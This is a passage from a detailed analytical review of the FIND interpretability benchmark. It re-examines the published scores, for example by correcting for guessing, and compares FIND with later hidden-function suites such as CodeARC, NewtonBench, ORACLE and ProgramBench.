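The authors attribute this to the leniency of the unit test. Leniency explains why the scores for corrupted functions were not much lower, but not why they were higher. The difference was small and could be due to chance. Or the judge may have learned during training to favour the answer "undefined". Its training data included true descriptions of all 50 corrupted functions, and if "undefined" was more common among right answers than among distractors, picking it would have improved the judge's accuracy.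 Counting how often "undefined" appears as a right answer and as a distractor in the released training data would help to settle this.

Schwettmann and colleagues suggest including more examples from the exceptional region when a study is specifically about exceptions. If five of the ten triplets came from that region, an interpreter that missed the exception would score about 6.7 on average. Reporting separate scores for ordinary and exceptional inputs would be clearer still. The same interpreter would get about 100% on ordinary inputs and 33% on exceptional ones, which is easier to interpret than a combined score of 8.7.

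An interpreter can also invent an exception that the function doesn't have. If it wrongly said that an intact function excludes countries in Oceania, it would lose marks only when a test example came from there. A fair test would include examples from any region the interpreter claims is an exception.

### Comparing two descriptions directly

Schwettmann and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether the true description and the interpreter's description meant the same thing, and found it insensitive to small differences. GPT-4 marked "selective for inputs related to road transportation" and "selective for inputs related to transportation" as describing the same function. It also rated "maps countries to capitals" as highly similar to "maps countries to capitals except in South America".

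These objections are fair, but FIND's unit test misses much the same errors. Random distractors rarely distinguish a description of "transport" from one of "road transport", and a description that omits a continent loses about one mark in ten. The unit test's advantage is that researchers can fix it by choosing better examples, whereas a direct comparison depends on what the judge considers an important difference.

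Direct comparison appears to work better for formulas. *Think like a Scientist* (2026) gives a language model the true formula and the one a system discovered, and asks whether they are equivalent, allowing for small differences in the coefficients. *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that when LLM-SRBench's developers tested GPT-4o as a judge on 130 problems, it agreed with people 94.6% of the time. Equivalence between formulas is precise, and the judge can often check it by rearranging terms, whereas deciding whether two sentences describe the same neuron depends on how much detail the reader expects.

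A more specific question might help with sentences too. The judge could name an input for which the two descriptions predict different outputs, instead of rating their similarity. For the capitals function, Peru would be such an input. The evaluators could then run the hidden function on that input and see which description was right. Later benchmarks check code in a similar way, using differential testing, which automatically searches for inputs on which two programs give different outputs. Models available in 2026 are much stronger than the GPT-4 of 2023, so they might also do better at the original comparison, but any new trial should include the South America example.

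### Targeted tests

Schwettmann and colleagues propose three further tests for interpreters that give structured answers. Researchers could check whether the interpreter found the corrupted part of the domain, named the components of a composed function, and identified the type of noise.

The corrupted interval would be the easiest to test. The numeric prompt already includes a request for its bounds, and the ground-truth definition contains the correct ones. A natural score is the IoU from the pet example, applied to intervals. It divides the length that the reported and true intervals share by the total length they cover. If the true interval runs from 40 to 50 and the interpreter reports 42 to 52, they share 8 units and cover 12, so the score is 0.67. Missing the interval would score 0, whereas the same mistake usually passes under FIND's current rule.

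Such a test must also count false alarms, like the one GPT-4 raised about the tanh function, by measuring how often an interpreter reports a corrupted interval in an intact function. If researchers measured success only on corrupted functions, an interpreter could score better by always reporting an interval.

Naming the components of a composition is harder to score fairly. The generator could have built some functions, such as a quadratic, in more than one way, so the test would have to accept every equivalent answer or exclude those functions. For noise, the interpreter could choose between Normal, uniform, Poisson and none. The "none" option is important because most functions have no added noise.

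A more basic limitation is that all of these tests score only the final answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* compared its agent, which designed its own experiments and used them to test and refine its hypotheses, with a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and wrote its explanations in one pass. The two scored about the same because the evaluation gave no credit for the agent's process.

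FIND's published dialogues show which inputs an interpreter queried, so if it missed a corrupted interval, readers can check whether any of its queries landed inside. An interpreter that never queried the interval needs a better search strategy, while one that received the odd outputs and ignored them needs to reason better about its evidence, and more queries alone would not help.

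## What the published FIND scores show

The table shows 2023 results from Schwettmann and colleagues for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with 13 and 70 billion parameters, each run as an agent without exemplars. The first two columns give success rates for code. The last three give the share of unit-test questions that the judge answered correctly, which would be 0.33 by guessing.

| Interpreter | Numeric code | String code | String descriptions | Entities | Relations |
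|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Llama-2-70b | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.78 |

GPT-4 scored highest in every column. The language scores overstate how well all four models did, because even a useless description receives about a third of the marks.

### Correcting for guesses

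Suppose that a description tells the judge the answer to a fraction k of the questions, and that the judge guesses among the three options on the rest. The expected score is then s = k + (1 − k)/3. Solving for k gives

k = (s − 1/3) / (2/3)

GPT-4's 0.56 on entity functions becomes 0.34. The description settled 34% of the questions, and lucky guesses on the other 66% added 22 points.

| Interpreter | String descriptions, corrected | Entities, corrected | Relations, corrected |
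|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b | 0 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Llama-2-70b | 0 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.67 |

Llama 2's descriptions of string and entity functions were worthless on average, as one would expect from a model that often made up outputs instead of running the function. The larger version was no better than the smaller one. GPT-3.5 described string functions reasonably well, but its descriptions of entity functions were almost worthless. GPT-4's entity score falls to about the level of its numeric score, so the synthetic neurons were much harder for it than the published 0.56 suggests.

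Oddly, Llama 2 scored higher than GPT-3.5 on relations. Some of this could be chance, because there are only 75 relation functions, and an average near 0.4 over that many can have a standard error of up to 0.06. The judge may also do better than one in three on relations even with an uninformative description. If an uninformative description would score 0.46, the same as Llama 2, GPT-4's corrected score for relations should be 0.59 rather than 0.67.

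### The code scores

The code tests don't offer three options to pick from, so their scores need no correction for guessing. They are still hard to interpret, because the test passes some serious errors and fails some small ones. A numeric answer that misses a corrupted interval will usually pass, so GPT-4's 0.33 may be too high. But a small error in the period of a wave can make an answer fail. If the hidden function is a sine with a period of 5.9 and the interpreter describes it as a sine with a period of 6, the two waves agree near zero but drift out of step further away. Over the whole range from −128 to 128, the NMSE is about 1.3, which is worse than the score for answering 0 everywhere. By this calculation, which is not in the paper, the period has to be right to within about 0.4% for the answer to pass.

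GPT-4 had no way to run its own code, so it couldn't fit constants to the data or check its answer against earlier outputs. It therefore probably failed on some functions whose form it had identified.

On string functions, GPT-4 scored 0.73 for its descriptions after correction for guessing but only 0.23 for its code, so the correction removes little of the gap between the two tests. An interpreter that solved only the single-operation functions, which make up 30% of the set, would score about 0.30 on code, more than GPT-4 did. Some of GPT-4's code may have failed because of programming mistakes in an otherwise correct answer.

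### Ordinary words and rare concepts

The entity scores are low mainly because the agents tend to start with everyday words. If all of these words score near zero, the agent has nothing to build a hypothesis on. The paper's printed dialogue about the road-transport neuron is an easy case because "car" was among GPT-4's first six words.

Exemplars remove this difficulty because two of the ten are related to the hidden concept. The next table compares GPT-4's scores when it uses only exemplars, only its own queries, or both.

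| What GPT-4 had to work with | Entities | Entities, corrected | Relations | Relations, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten exemplars, no further queries | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Its own queries only | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Ten exemplars, then its own queries | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

These results only partly support Schwettmann and colleagues' description, in their introduction, of the best agent as "out-performing non-interactive methods". On entities, the non-interactive method beat the unaided agent by a wide margin, and adding queries to the exemplars brought no improvement. On relations, the unaided agent was ahead by 0.04, a gap that could easily be due to chance. These averages vary with the choice of functions: GPT-4's descriptions averaged 0.715 on the 25 relation functions used to compare the judge with people. The clear gain from interaction is the rise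 from 0.74 to 0.92 on relations, which required both exemplars and queries. The researchers ran no non-interactive method on numeric or string functions, which make up 88% of the suite.

The comparison on entities isn't fair to the unaided agent either. The people who supplied the two relevant words as exemplars knew the concept, so they had already done the hardest part of the search. The agent then only had to say what the words had in common, and GPT-3.5 could do that almost as well as GPT-4. With the exemplars, GPT-3.5's entity score rose from 0.39 to 0.88. So GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 on synthetic neurons was almost entirely in finding a relevant word.

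Testing interpreters with exemplars is reasonable because a researcher studying a real network can often get such examples by running a large body of text through it, as Bills and colleagues did with GPT-2 XL. But two of FIND's ten exemplars are guaranteed to be relevant, while a search through text may miss relevant examples for a neuron that responds to something rare.

Interpreters may even have guessed some of the answers from the list of exemplars alone, without running the function. The eight distractors come from lists for other concepts, so the two relevant words may be the only ones on the same topic. A reader who saw "humidity" and "temperature" among eight unrelated words could guess that the topic was the weather. This would explain why exemplars raised Llama 2's scores on entities but not on relations, where knowing that two of the inputs are countries doesn't reveal what the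 function does with them. Schwettmann and colleagues write that exemplars improved Llama 2's performance "slightly", but its entity scores rose from 0.34 to 0.58 for the smaller version and 0.62 for the larger one, or from 0.01 to 0.37 and 0.43 after correction. Its relation scores fell slightly, to 0.42 and 0.46. A simple control would be to show an interpreter the ten words without their outputs and score its guess.

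With exemplars, GPT-3.5 and both versions of GPT-4 scored 0.88 or 0.89 on entities. Two-concept neurons could explain why none scored higher. An interpreter that described all 140 single-concept neurons perfectly would average about 0.98 on them, since the judge makes a few errors. If it found just one concept in each of the other 60, it would average about 0.67 on those and 0.89 overall. This is only a guess from the averages, but it fits the paper's finding that complex functions were usually harder to describe than atomic ones.

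Later work on real networks also found little benefit from letting the interpreter choose its experiments. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, the agent made 6,382 tool calls across six known circuits, about 14 per component, but scored about the same as a one-pass system given fixed results from ten task prompts and standard interpretability tools. As with FIND's exemplars, people had already selected evidence likely to be relevant, so neither comparison shows how well a non-interactive method would do without preselected evidence.

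### Where the 48% comes from

The introduction to the FIND paper reports that the best agent "fails to adequately describe 48% of functions", but Schwettmann and colleagues don't explain how they calculated this figure. The published averages can give very different failure rates, depending on whether success on a string function is judged by the agent's code or its description, and whether the four types of function are weighted equally or by their numbers. If they are weighted by number, the 2,000 numeric and string functions dominate the result.

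| Scores used for the GPT-4 agent | Failure rate if each type counts equally | Failure rate if each function counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| String code, other scores as published | 53% | 68% |
| String descriptions, other scores as published | 38% | 42% |
| String descriptions, all language scores corrected for guessing | 48% | 48% |

The last row matches the paper's 48% under both weightings. The researchers may have corrected for guesses, but the paper never mentions doing so, and the match could be a coincidence, since anyone who tries enough combinations will eventually get 48%. They may instead have counted the individual functions that scored below some threshold, a count that can't be reproduced from the averages. They have published the full dialogues for their baselines, so others could recount the failures function by function.

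If the last row is the right explanation, the headline depends on the less strict of the two string scores. On the stricter one, the code test, GPT-4 failed on 77% of the string functions. A fair summary would be that GPT-4 described the general behaviour of about half the functions, but could write working code for only about a quarter of those where the benchmark asked for it (0.33 on numeric functions and 0.23 on strings, an average of 0.28).

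The figure also depends on what counts as an adequate description. GPT-4 missed the exception in almost all of the corrupted relation functions, probably because it took too few samples, as Schwettmann and colleagues think. Only 25 of the 75 relation functions have no exception, so if an adequate description must mention any exception, GPT-4 succeeded on little more than a third of the 75 at best. Replacing the corrected 0.67 with one third raises the overall failure rate in the last row from 48% to 49% if every function counts equally, and to 57% if every type counts equally.

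Schwettmann and colleagues conclude that language models captured the overall behaviour of functions but missed local details. The dialogues are better evidence for this than the scores, because leaving out a detail lowers an interpreter's score only slightly.

### FIND since 2023

All of these scores are for models from 2023. No one appears to have published a FIND score for a model released in 2024 or later, although researchers still cite the benchmark. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) lists it among its references, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* cites it, but its own tests use real circuits.

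The 2023 results therefore do not show how well current models would do on FIND. Scores on other suites do not show this either, because their tasks and scoring differ from FIND's. In *Toward Interactive Understanding of Code APIs* (2026), the best model, Claude Opus 4, described over 45% of a set of code methods poorly. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tests models as recent as Claude Opus 5 on interpretability research. When Schwettmann and colleagues wrote that "current" language models alone were unlikely to automate interpretability robustly, they were referring to GPT-4 and its contemporaries.

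A new test would probably change the agent as well as the model. FIND's agents had one command, which ran the hidden function. According to MIT CSAIL, the same group's 2024 agent, MAIA, runs experiments by combining interpretability routines into Python programs. An agent that could write and run its own programs could fit the constants of a sine wave or query 10,000 words at once. If a new agent scored higher than GPT-4 did, researchers would also need to test the new model with the old command to see how much of the gain came from the model.

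Most of FIND should still be usable. Schwettmann and colleagues deposited version 1.0.1 of the dataset, from June 2023, in the open research archive Zenodo. Researchers can run the 2,000 numeric and string functions and score an interpreter's code without any language model other than the interpreter.

The other 275 functions need more work because researchers must host Vicuna themselves. Schwettmann and colleagues used two consumer graphics cards, NVIDIA RTX 3090s, for their baselines. The sample script in the paper calls Vicuna through ChatCompletion, a command that OpenAI removed from its Python library in version 1.0, in November 2023, so anyone running the script today has to install an older version of the library or rewrite the call. The script for a synthetic neuron also looks up the probabilities of the tokens 0 and 1 in a table covering Vicuna's whole vocabulary, so a server that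 returns only the few most likely tokens won't work without changes.

Scoring natural-language descriptions, including those of string functions, requires a second hosted model, vicuna-evaluator. A team that wanted a quick result for a 2026 model could leave out both Vicuna models and report only the code scores. It could compare these with GPT-4's 0.33 and 0.23, but it would have no scores for synthetic neurons or factual relations, the functions that most resemble parts of a language model.

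## Suites that hide programs, circuits and physical systems

Several later benchmarks set much the same task as FIND, but outside interpretability research. They test whether a language model can reverse-engineer software or discover a scientific law. They hide Python functions, ciphers, circuits or altered laws of physics, and the model has to work out the rule from experiments. Researchers have also run these suites on models newer than the 2023 GPT-4.

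### Counterexamples in CodeARC

*CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) hides 1,114 Python functions taken from three public collections of programming exercises. Most (905) come from APPS, which includes competition-style problems. The functions average 9.5 lines and the longest has 74, so many of them are more complicated than FIND's string functions, which have at most two operations.

The interpreter starts with ten input-output pairs whose inputs GPT-4o wrote. It can then query inputs of its own choice until it has seen 30 pairs in total. It answers with a Python function that should behave exactly like the hidden one, and does not describe the function in words.

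CodeARC marks this answer by differential testing. The tester runs the hidden function and the interpreter's program on the same inputs and compares the results. If it finds a difference, it returns the input and both outputs as a counterexample. Otherwise the program passes. Wei and colleagues use two existing tools, Pynguin, which generates tests for Python code, and Mokav, which has a language model look for inputs that make the two programs' outputs differ.

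FIND's test inputs do not depend on the interpreter's answer, but a differential tester can choose inputs based on that answer. For example, if the hidden function changes only the letter j, ten random words may not include a j, but a tester that has both programs can look for a word that does. A program passes if the tester finds no difference, but it may still be wrong, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent.

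The interpreter can call the tester twice, which gives it an approximate form of the equivalence queries that FIND lacks. In one case, the hidden function checks whether all the items in a list are different. The interpreter's first program compared every pair of items and matched all the examples. The tester then found a list that crashed the hidden function but not the interpreter's program. The interpreter inferred that the hidden function must put the items into a Python set, which accepts only certain types of item, and its second program passed. "Checks whether all items are different" would describe both programs well. Matching the crash matters for replacing software, but it is a stricter standard than most descriptions of a neuron need to meet.

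The table shows results for six of the 18 models that Wei and colleagues tested. "Neutral" means that every function was named "solution", and "meaningful" means that functions kept their original names, such as "is_palindrome".

| Interpreter | Success, neutral names | Success, meaningful names | Average pairs seen, neutral names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.8% | 11.0% | 29.3 |
| GPT-4o | 28.7% | 37.8% | 25.2 |
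| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.8% | 39.0% | 24.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.3% | 49.8% | 20.3 |
| o1-mini | 47.7% | 53.2% | 21.5 |
| o3-mini | 52.7% | 59.5% | 16.0 |

The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, made only about six queries of its own per function, while GPT-4o made about 15. The top three models are all reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

Several rules often fit the same ten examples. Of the first programs that o3-mini wrote, 67.6% reproduced all ten starting examples but only 38.9% passed the tester. So more than two-fifths of the programs that fitted the examples were wrong.

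### What a function's name gives away

A meaningful function name gives the interpreter a hypothesis before it sees any data. If the name is "is_palindrome", the interpreter only has to work out details, such as whether capital letters count. GPT-4o solved about a third more functions with meaningful names than with neutral ones, and Llama-3.2-3B solved more than twice as many, but o3-mini gained only 13%. The stronger models could apparently infer more of the rule from the data. Neurons in a real network don't have meaningful names, so the scores with neutral names are more relevant to interpretability.

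An interpreter can still use prior knowledge when functions have neutral names. If a function returns "true" for "level" and "false" for "apple", anyone who knows what a palindrome is will soon think of it. People wrote these functions to do recognisable jobs, so an interpreter can try familiar rules first. This approach helps much less with a FIND function that shifts the last letter forward in the alphabet and then reverses the word.

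The interpreter may also have seen the hidden code during training, since all three source collections date from 2021 and are public. Wei and colleagues left out the text of the exercises, which makes it harder for a model to match a problem to a memorised solution. But a model could still recognise an exercise from its function name, or from its inputs and outputs. The naming comparison doesn't measure how often this happens, because a name would raise the score whether it helped the model work out the rule or recall the code. A further test could change a detail in each function, so that the memorised solution was wrong, and measure how far the scores fell.

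Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on records of GPT-4o solving other functions. They let GPT-4o read the code so that it could choose and explain useful queries. The training raised Llama's success rate from 19.3% to 25.3% with meaningful names, but only from 13.7% to 15.0% with neutral ones.

Other suites vary prior knowledge more deliberately. *PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) provides interactive physics problems in which researchers can control how much the model is told in advance. *NewtonBench* makes some prior knowledge misleading.

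### Altered laws of physics

*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) starts with 12 laws of physics, such as Newton's law of gravitation and Hooke's law for springs, and changes their operators or exponents. For instance, gravity might weaken with the cube of distance instead of the square, so an interpreter that returns the textbook formula gets the wrong answer. Three experts checked that the altered laws remained physically plausible. The benchmark contains 108 laws at three levels of difficulty.

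Each law appears in three settings, which makes 324 tasks. In the simplest, the interpreter chooses values such as two masses and a distance, and receives the force between them. In the other two, the hidden law is one equation in a larger system. The interpreter knows the other equations but sees only the system's final output, such as the motion of an object, and has to work backwards to the force. This is closer to studying a component inside a neural network, whose effect on the final output passes through later layers.

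The interpreter submits a formula as a Python function. A language model then checks whether the formula has the same mathematical form as the hidden law, ignoring the values of physical constants. Its verdicts matched those of human experts 98.3% of the time. A separate measure compares the formula's numerical predictions with the true outputs.

The same answer could therefore pass NewtonBench's main test and fail FIND's, or the reverse. A sine with a period of 6 instead of 5.9 fails FIND's test but would probably pass NewtonBench's, because it has the right form. The answer "always 20" for 3 sin(x) + 20 passes FIND's test but has the wrong form.

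GPT-5 did best of the 11 models, getting 75.9% of the laws right overall. On the hardest laws in the most complex systems, it scored 40.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 16.7%, and none of the other nine models reached 6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96.5% on the easiest laws in the simplest systems. GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before answering, scored 5.8% overall.

Zheng and colleagues also added random noise to the outputs and tested GPT-5-mini again. Even at the lowest noise level, 0.0001, accuracy fell by 12–16%. As they increased the noise to 0.1, accuracy kept falling, but the model's numerical prediction errors stayed fairly stable. The model increasingly found formulas that fitted the data but had the wrong form. FIND's numeric score would not detect this failure because it depends only on the outputs.

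A tool for running Python code helped weaker models and slightly hurt most of the stronger ones. GPT-4.1 rose from 5.8% to 18.9%, while GPT-5 fell from 75.9% to 73.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 50.6% to 40.9%. Weaker models used the tool largely for arithmetic, while GPT-5-mini used it mainly to fit formulas to data. Zheng and colleagues suspect that strong models settled too early on a formula that fitted fairly well, but they call the evidence suggestive because it is only a correlation. Giving FIND's agents a way to run code might therefore not improve every model's score.

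*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) takes a similar approach with simulated scenes of moving objects. Of its 15 basic scenes, 14 each change one physical law, and the other has ordinary physics and a grey tile on the floor that does nothing. An interpreter that expects something strange may attribute an effect to the tile, much as GPT-4 reported noise in FIND's tanh function after the prompt mentioned noise.

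### Six kinds of hidden system

*Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents ORACLE, a smaller suite that covers a wider range of problems. It has 96 hidden systems, 51 easy and 45 hard, in six categories.

| Hidden system | What a query returns | What the interpreter must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | The value of a variable at a chosen step | Values for new inputs |
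| Boolean circuit | The output of every gate for a chosen row of 0s and 1s | Gate outputs for new rows |
| Mechanical system | The positions of all objects at a chosen time | Positions at new times |
| Cipher | The encrypted version of a chosen text | Encrypted versions of new texts |
| Puzzle | The puzzle's response to a move | The hidden answer |
| Opponent in a game | The course of a game against it | A high score against the same opponent |

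(A Boolean circuit combines 0s and 1s with simple gates, such as an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1.)

For algorithms and circuits, the interpreter sees intermediate results as well as the final output, as it would in the white-box problems planned for FIND.

In ORACLE, the interpreter has 10 or 20 rounds of queries, then predicts outputs for inputs it hasn't tried. Its score is the share it gets right, and it never has to describe the rule. In the game tasks, its score is compared with that of the best possible strategy. Scoring predictions avoids relying on a label that may not match the function's behaviour. Language models wrote and debugged the code for the hidden systems, and if a mistake survived, the interpreter would still get credit for predicting what the code really does. However, the interpreter can predict correctly without producing an explanation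 that anyone else could use.

Yin and colleagues tried 32 models and kept the 19 that passed a short entry test. With ten rounds and one attempt per question, OpenAI's o3 came first in five of the six categories. It scored above 70% on most easy systems and about 40% on most hard ones. With 20 rounds and two attempts, average accuracy rose by more than 10% for algorithms, circuits and puzzles but hardly changed for the other three categories. It's hard to say how much of the increase came from the extra rounds, because a second attempt would raise scores by itself.

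### Whether choosing the queries helps

Choosing its own queries can help an interpreter by producing better data, or by letting it use each result to decide what to try next. Yin and colleagues tested the second possibility with Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3-mini and o4-mini on circuits and ciphers, showing the models results either after each query or only after they had made all their queries. The scores were almost the same, so the models seemed to gain little from adapting their queries.

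The queries show why the models failed. One hidden cipher, the zigzag, rearranges the letters of a text. A one-letter message comes back unchanged, but Gemini 2.5 Pro used four of its ten queries on single letters. A query such as "abcdefghij" would have shown where each of ten letters went. o4-mini was given a circuit that combined eight inputs with "exclusive or". It mostly switched on one input at a time, and only one of its ten queries switched on two. With only one input on, "exclusive or" and ordinary "or" give the same output. Both models then got every test question wrong.

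Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, compared chosen queries with data that the model simply received. They used three kinds of hidden function, none of them noisy:

- **List programs.** There are 100, each of which transforms a list of numbers, for instance by returning its third item.
- **Formal languages.** There are 46, each a rule for which strings are allowed, such as some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. The interpreter submits a string and learns whether it is allowed.
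- **Equations.** All have one form from economics, which gives a basket of goods a value. The interpreter submits two baskets and learns which is worth more, and must find the weight of each good and one other constant.

The researchers first gave GPT-4o between 2 and 100 random examples. Its answers stopped improving after about ten. A Bayesian model, which starts with a range of possible rules and updates their probabilities as data arrive, kept improving. The comparison favours the Bayesian model because the researchers included the right rule among its options. Still, the examples contained enough information for GPT-4o to do better than it did.

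GPT-4o described a program that returns the third item of a list as one that sorts the list and then returns the third item. The first example contradicted this, because the list began 97, 53, 5 and the output was 5, while the third-smallest number was 51. Geng and colleagues call this error *overcomplication*, and it accounted for 17 of the 20 list-program failures they examined. Among the equations, 16 of 20 failures were *overlooking*, in which the model drew a vague or careless conclusion without using the data properly.

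Choosing its own queries helped GPT-4o with all three kinds of function. It started with ten random examples and improved as it made up to 50 queries. To test whether the queries had simply produced better data, the researchers gave GPT-4o the same data as ready-made examples, and it did worse than when it made the queries itself. Llama-3.3-70B also gained less from the data GPT-4o had collected than from making its own queries. These results suggest that part of the benefit comes from a model testing its own hypotheses. But the ready-made data did not include GPT-4o's notes analysing earlier results, which may explain some of the difference.

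The form of those notes greatly affected GPT-4o's score on list programs. It scored 43.4 with no written analysis between queries, 50.8 when it could analyse the data freely, and 19.2 when it had to write its hypothesis as a Python program. On the equations, however, writing a program worked slightly better than free analysis.

Another GPT-4o model assigned these scores by comparing each answer with the true rule. For list programs, its instructions allowed up to five points for correctness and five for simplicity, so a simple but wrong answer could earn half marks. For formal languages, however, its instructions allowed no points for simplicity if the answer was completely wrong.

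In an additional experiment with board games, letting the interpreter choose its queries brought no benefit. Each query required it to construct a position, suggest a move and predict the result. Geng and colleagues think this made useful tests too hard to design.

In CodeARC, letting models query the hidden function improved their results modestly. With only the ten starting examples and no queries, o3-mini solved 51.3% of the functions across both naming versions. It solved 53.8% with a limit of 20 pairs and 56.1% with a limit of 30. For o1-mini, the figures were 43.7%, 49.6% and 50.5%. The gain from queries was probably modest because GPT-4o had already chosen varied examples. FIND's exemplars had a similar effect on synthetic neurons. More calls to CodeARC's tester also improved results for all four models that Wei and colleagues tested this way.

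### Newer models and larger programs

Researchers are now using these suites to test ways of improving an agent. In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) used NewtonBench and two newer suites with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, Gemini-3.7-Flash and Muse-Glimmer-30B.

One of the newer suites, ActiveSciBench-Chem, comes from *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026). It hides the formula for the speed of a chemical reaction, which can depend on seven quantities, including temperature and acidity. A language model judges whether the interpreter's formula has the right form. The other, DiscoverPhysics, hides the laws of a simulated world with unfamiliar physics. The interpreter sees noisy particle paths and must submit both a program and an explanation in words, so this suite is the most similar to FIND.

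Yu and colleagues first sorted the failures of Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite into four types. On NewtonBench, the most common was a claim that the model's own data did not support. On ActiveSciBench-Chem, the model more often considered too few hypotheses. In about a quarter of failures on each suite, it noticed evidence against its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis. The fourth type was programming and formatting mistakes.

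Their remedy, EpiCompass, keeps a record of every hypothesis and checks each one against all the results so far. The agent must review this record before submitting its answer. Such a check would have caught GPT-4's mistake on FIND's tanh function. EpiCompass improved the main score for all three models on all three suites. Compared with the best alternative method, the number of correct answers rose by up to 19.9% on NewtonBench and 21.0% on ActiveSciBench-Chem. These are relative gains, so a 20% gain could mean going from 50% correct to 60%.

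ProgramBench hides entire programs. In each of its 200 tasks, described in *SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026), the agent gets a command-line program that it can run but not read, along with the program's documentation, and must write a replacement. Hidden tests then compare the outputs of the two programs. Even strong models such as GPT-5.5 fully solved fewer than 1% of the tasks.

That figure is much lower than o3-mini's 52.7% on CodeARC partly because a large program has to pass many tests. An agent with a 99% chance of passing each of 500 independent tests would pass all of them less than 1% of the time. The share of tests passed is therefore more informative. Chen and colleagues raised this share by 6.9–21.3% by having one agent explore the program and write a specification before another wrote the code.

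An agent can find information and then fail to use it. Early in rebuilding gomplate, a program that fills in text templates, GPT-5.5 received a complete list of gomplate's function groups. It never mentioned six of those groups again and left them out of its final program, which caused 126 tests to fail. FIND's functions are too small to test whether an interpreter can keep track of this much information.

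### How they compare with FIND

The table compares FIND with the suites that have the clearest equivalents to its main features.

| Suite | Source of the hidden functions | Noise | Corrupted regions | Form of the answer | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIND | Mostly generated by a program | In 15% of numeric functions | In 15% of numeric functions and 50 of 75 relation functions | Words, code or both | No |
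| CodeARC | Collected from public exercises | No | None added | Code | Yes |
| ORACLE | Written by language models from people's descriptions | No | None added | Predictions or actions | No, but the interpreter learns whether each test answer is right |
| Geng and colleagues | Mostly collected from earlier research | No | None added | Words, or constants for equations | No, but the interpreter can check a predicted output |
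| NewtonBench | Known laws, altered and checked by experts | Only in a separate experiment | None added | Code | No |
| ProgramBench | Collected programs | No | None added | Code | No, but the agent can run both programs and compare them |

CodeARC tests whether an interpreter can repair a wrong answer after seeing a counterexample, which FIND never provides. FIND could provide counterexamples for its noiseless functions. If an interpreter submitted 3x for a line that is corrupted between 40 and 50, a differential tester could report that the hidden function returns 0 at 45. Noise would make counterexamples harder to identify, because two runs of the same function would give different outputs. Researchers could also use a differential tester on a real neuron if the description was a program that predicted activations. The tester could find errors in the description without a correct one for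 comparison, but it could never prove a description right.

The other suites also cover abilities FIND leaves out. NewtonBench and ActiveSciBench-Chem require the interpreter to separate the effects of several inputs, whereas FIND's numeric functions take only one input. ORACLE's games test whether the interpreter can act on what it has learned. The experiments by Geng and colleagues distinguish the ability to collect data from the ability to draw conclusions from it, while a single FIND score combines the two.

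FIND's synthetic neurons have no counterpart in these suites. Their outputs depend on the meanings of words, so an interpreter can't find the rule by arithmetic or by tracing the steps of a program. FIND also requires a description in words for most of its functions, while most of the other suites accept only code, predictions or constants.

The corrupted regions are the other major difference. Ordinary programs also have exceptions, but usually for a reason. The program that returns a list's third item gives "invalid input" for a list of two, and an experienced programmer would think to try a short list. Nothing about the line 3x suggests that it should fail between 40 and 50, so an interpreter that finds the exceptions in CodeARC by guessing what a programmer would have done could still miss that interval.

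## What the suites leave out

An interpreter in FIND sees a hidden function's inputs and outputs, but not the steps in between. Research on real networks usually examines those steps. Researchers record the activations inside a network, then change some of them to see how the output responds, which is impossible with a function in FIND. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model completing a sentence about the capital of France. Researchers copy a component's activation from a run about Italy into this run. If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, that component helps the model distinguish the two countries.

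### The same outputs from different steps

Such an interpreter can miss how a function computes its answer. For example, at least two procedures can do clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 makes 2. One adds the two hours and subtracts 12 if the total is 12 or more. Another turns each hour into an angle, at 30° per hour, calculates the cosine and sine of the combined angle, and converts the result back into an hour.

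| Stage | Adding and subtracting | Combining angles |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 9 and 5 | 270° and 150° |
| Intermediate result | 14 | Cosine 0.5, sine 0.87 |
| Output | 2 | 60°, which is 2 o'clock |

The two procedures agree on all 144 pairs of hours, so an interpreter could query every pair and still not know which procedure it was studying. If it described the second procedure as the first, it would get full marks on any test that compares outputs. The small transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied does clock arithmetic in roughly the second way, and Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers understood its method only in retrospect.

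Anyone who could change the intermediate results could immediately tell the two procedures apart. In the first, changing the intermediate result 14 to 15 changes the answer to 3. The second has no intermediate result of 14, but reversing the sign of its cosine changes the answer to 4.

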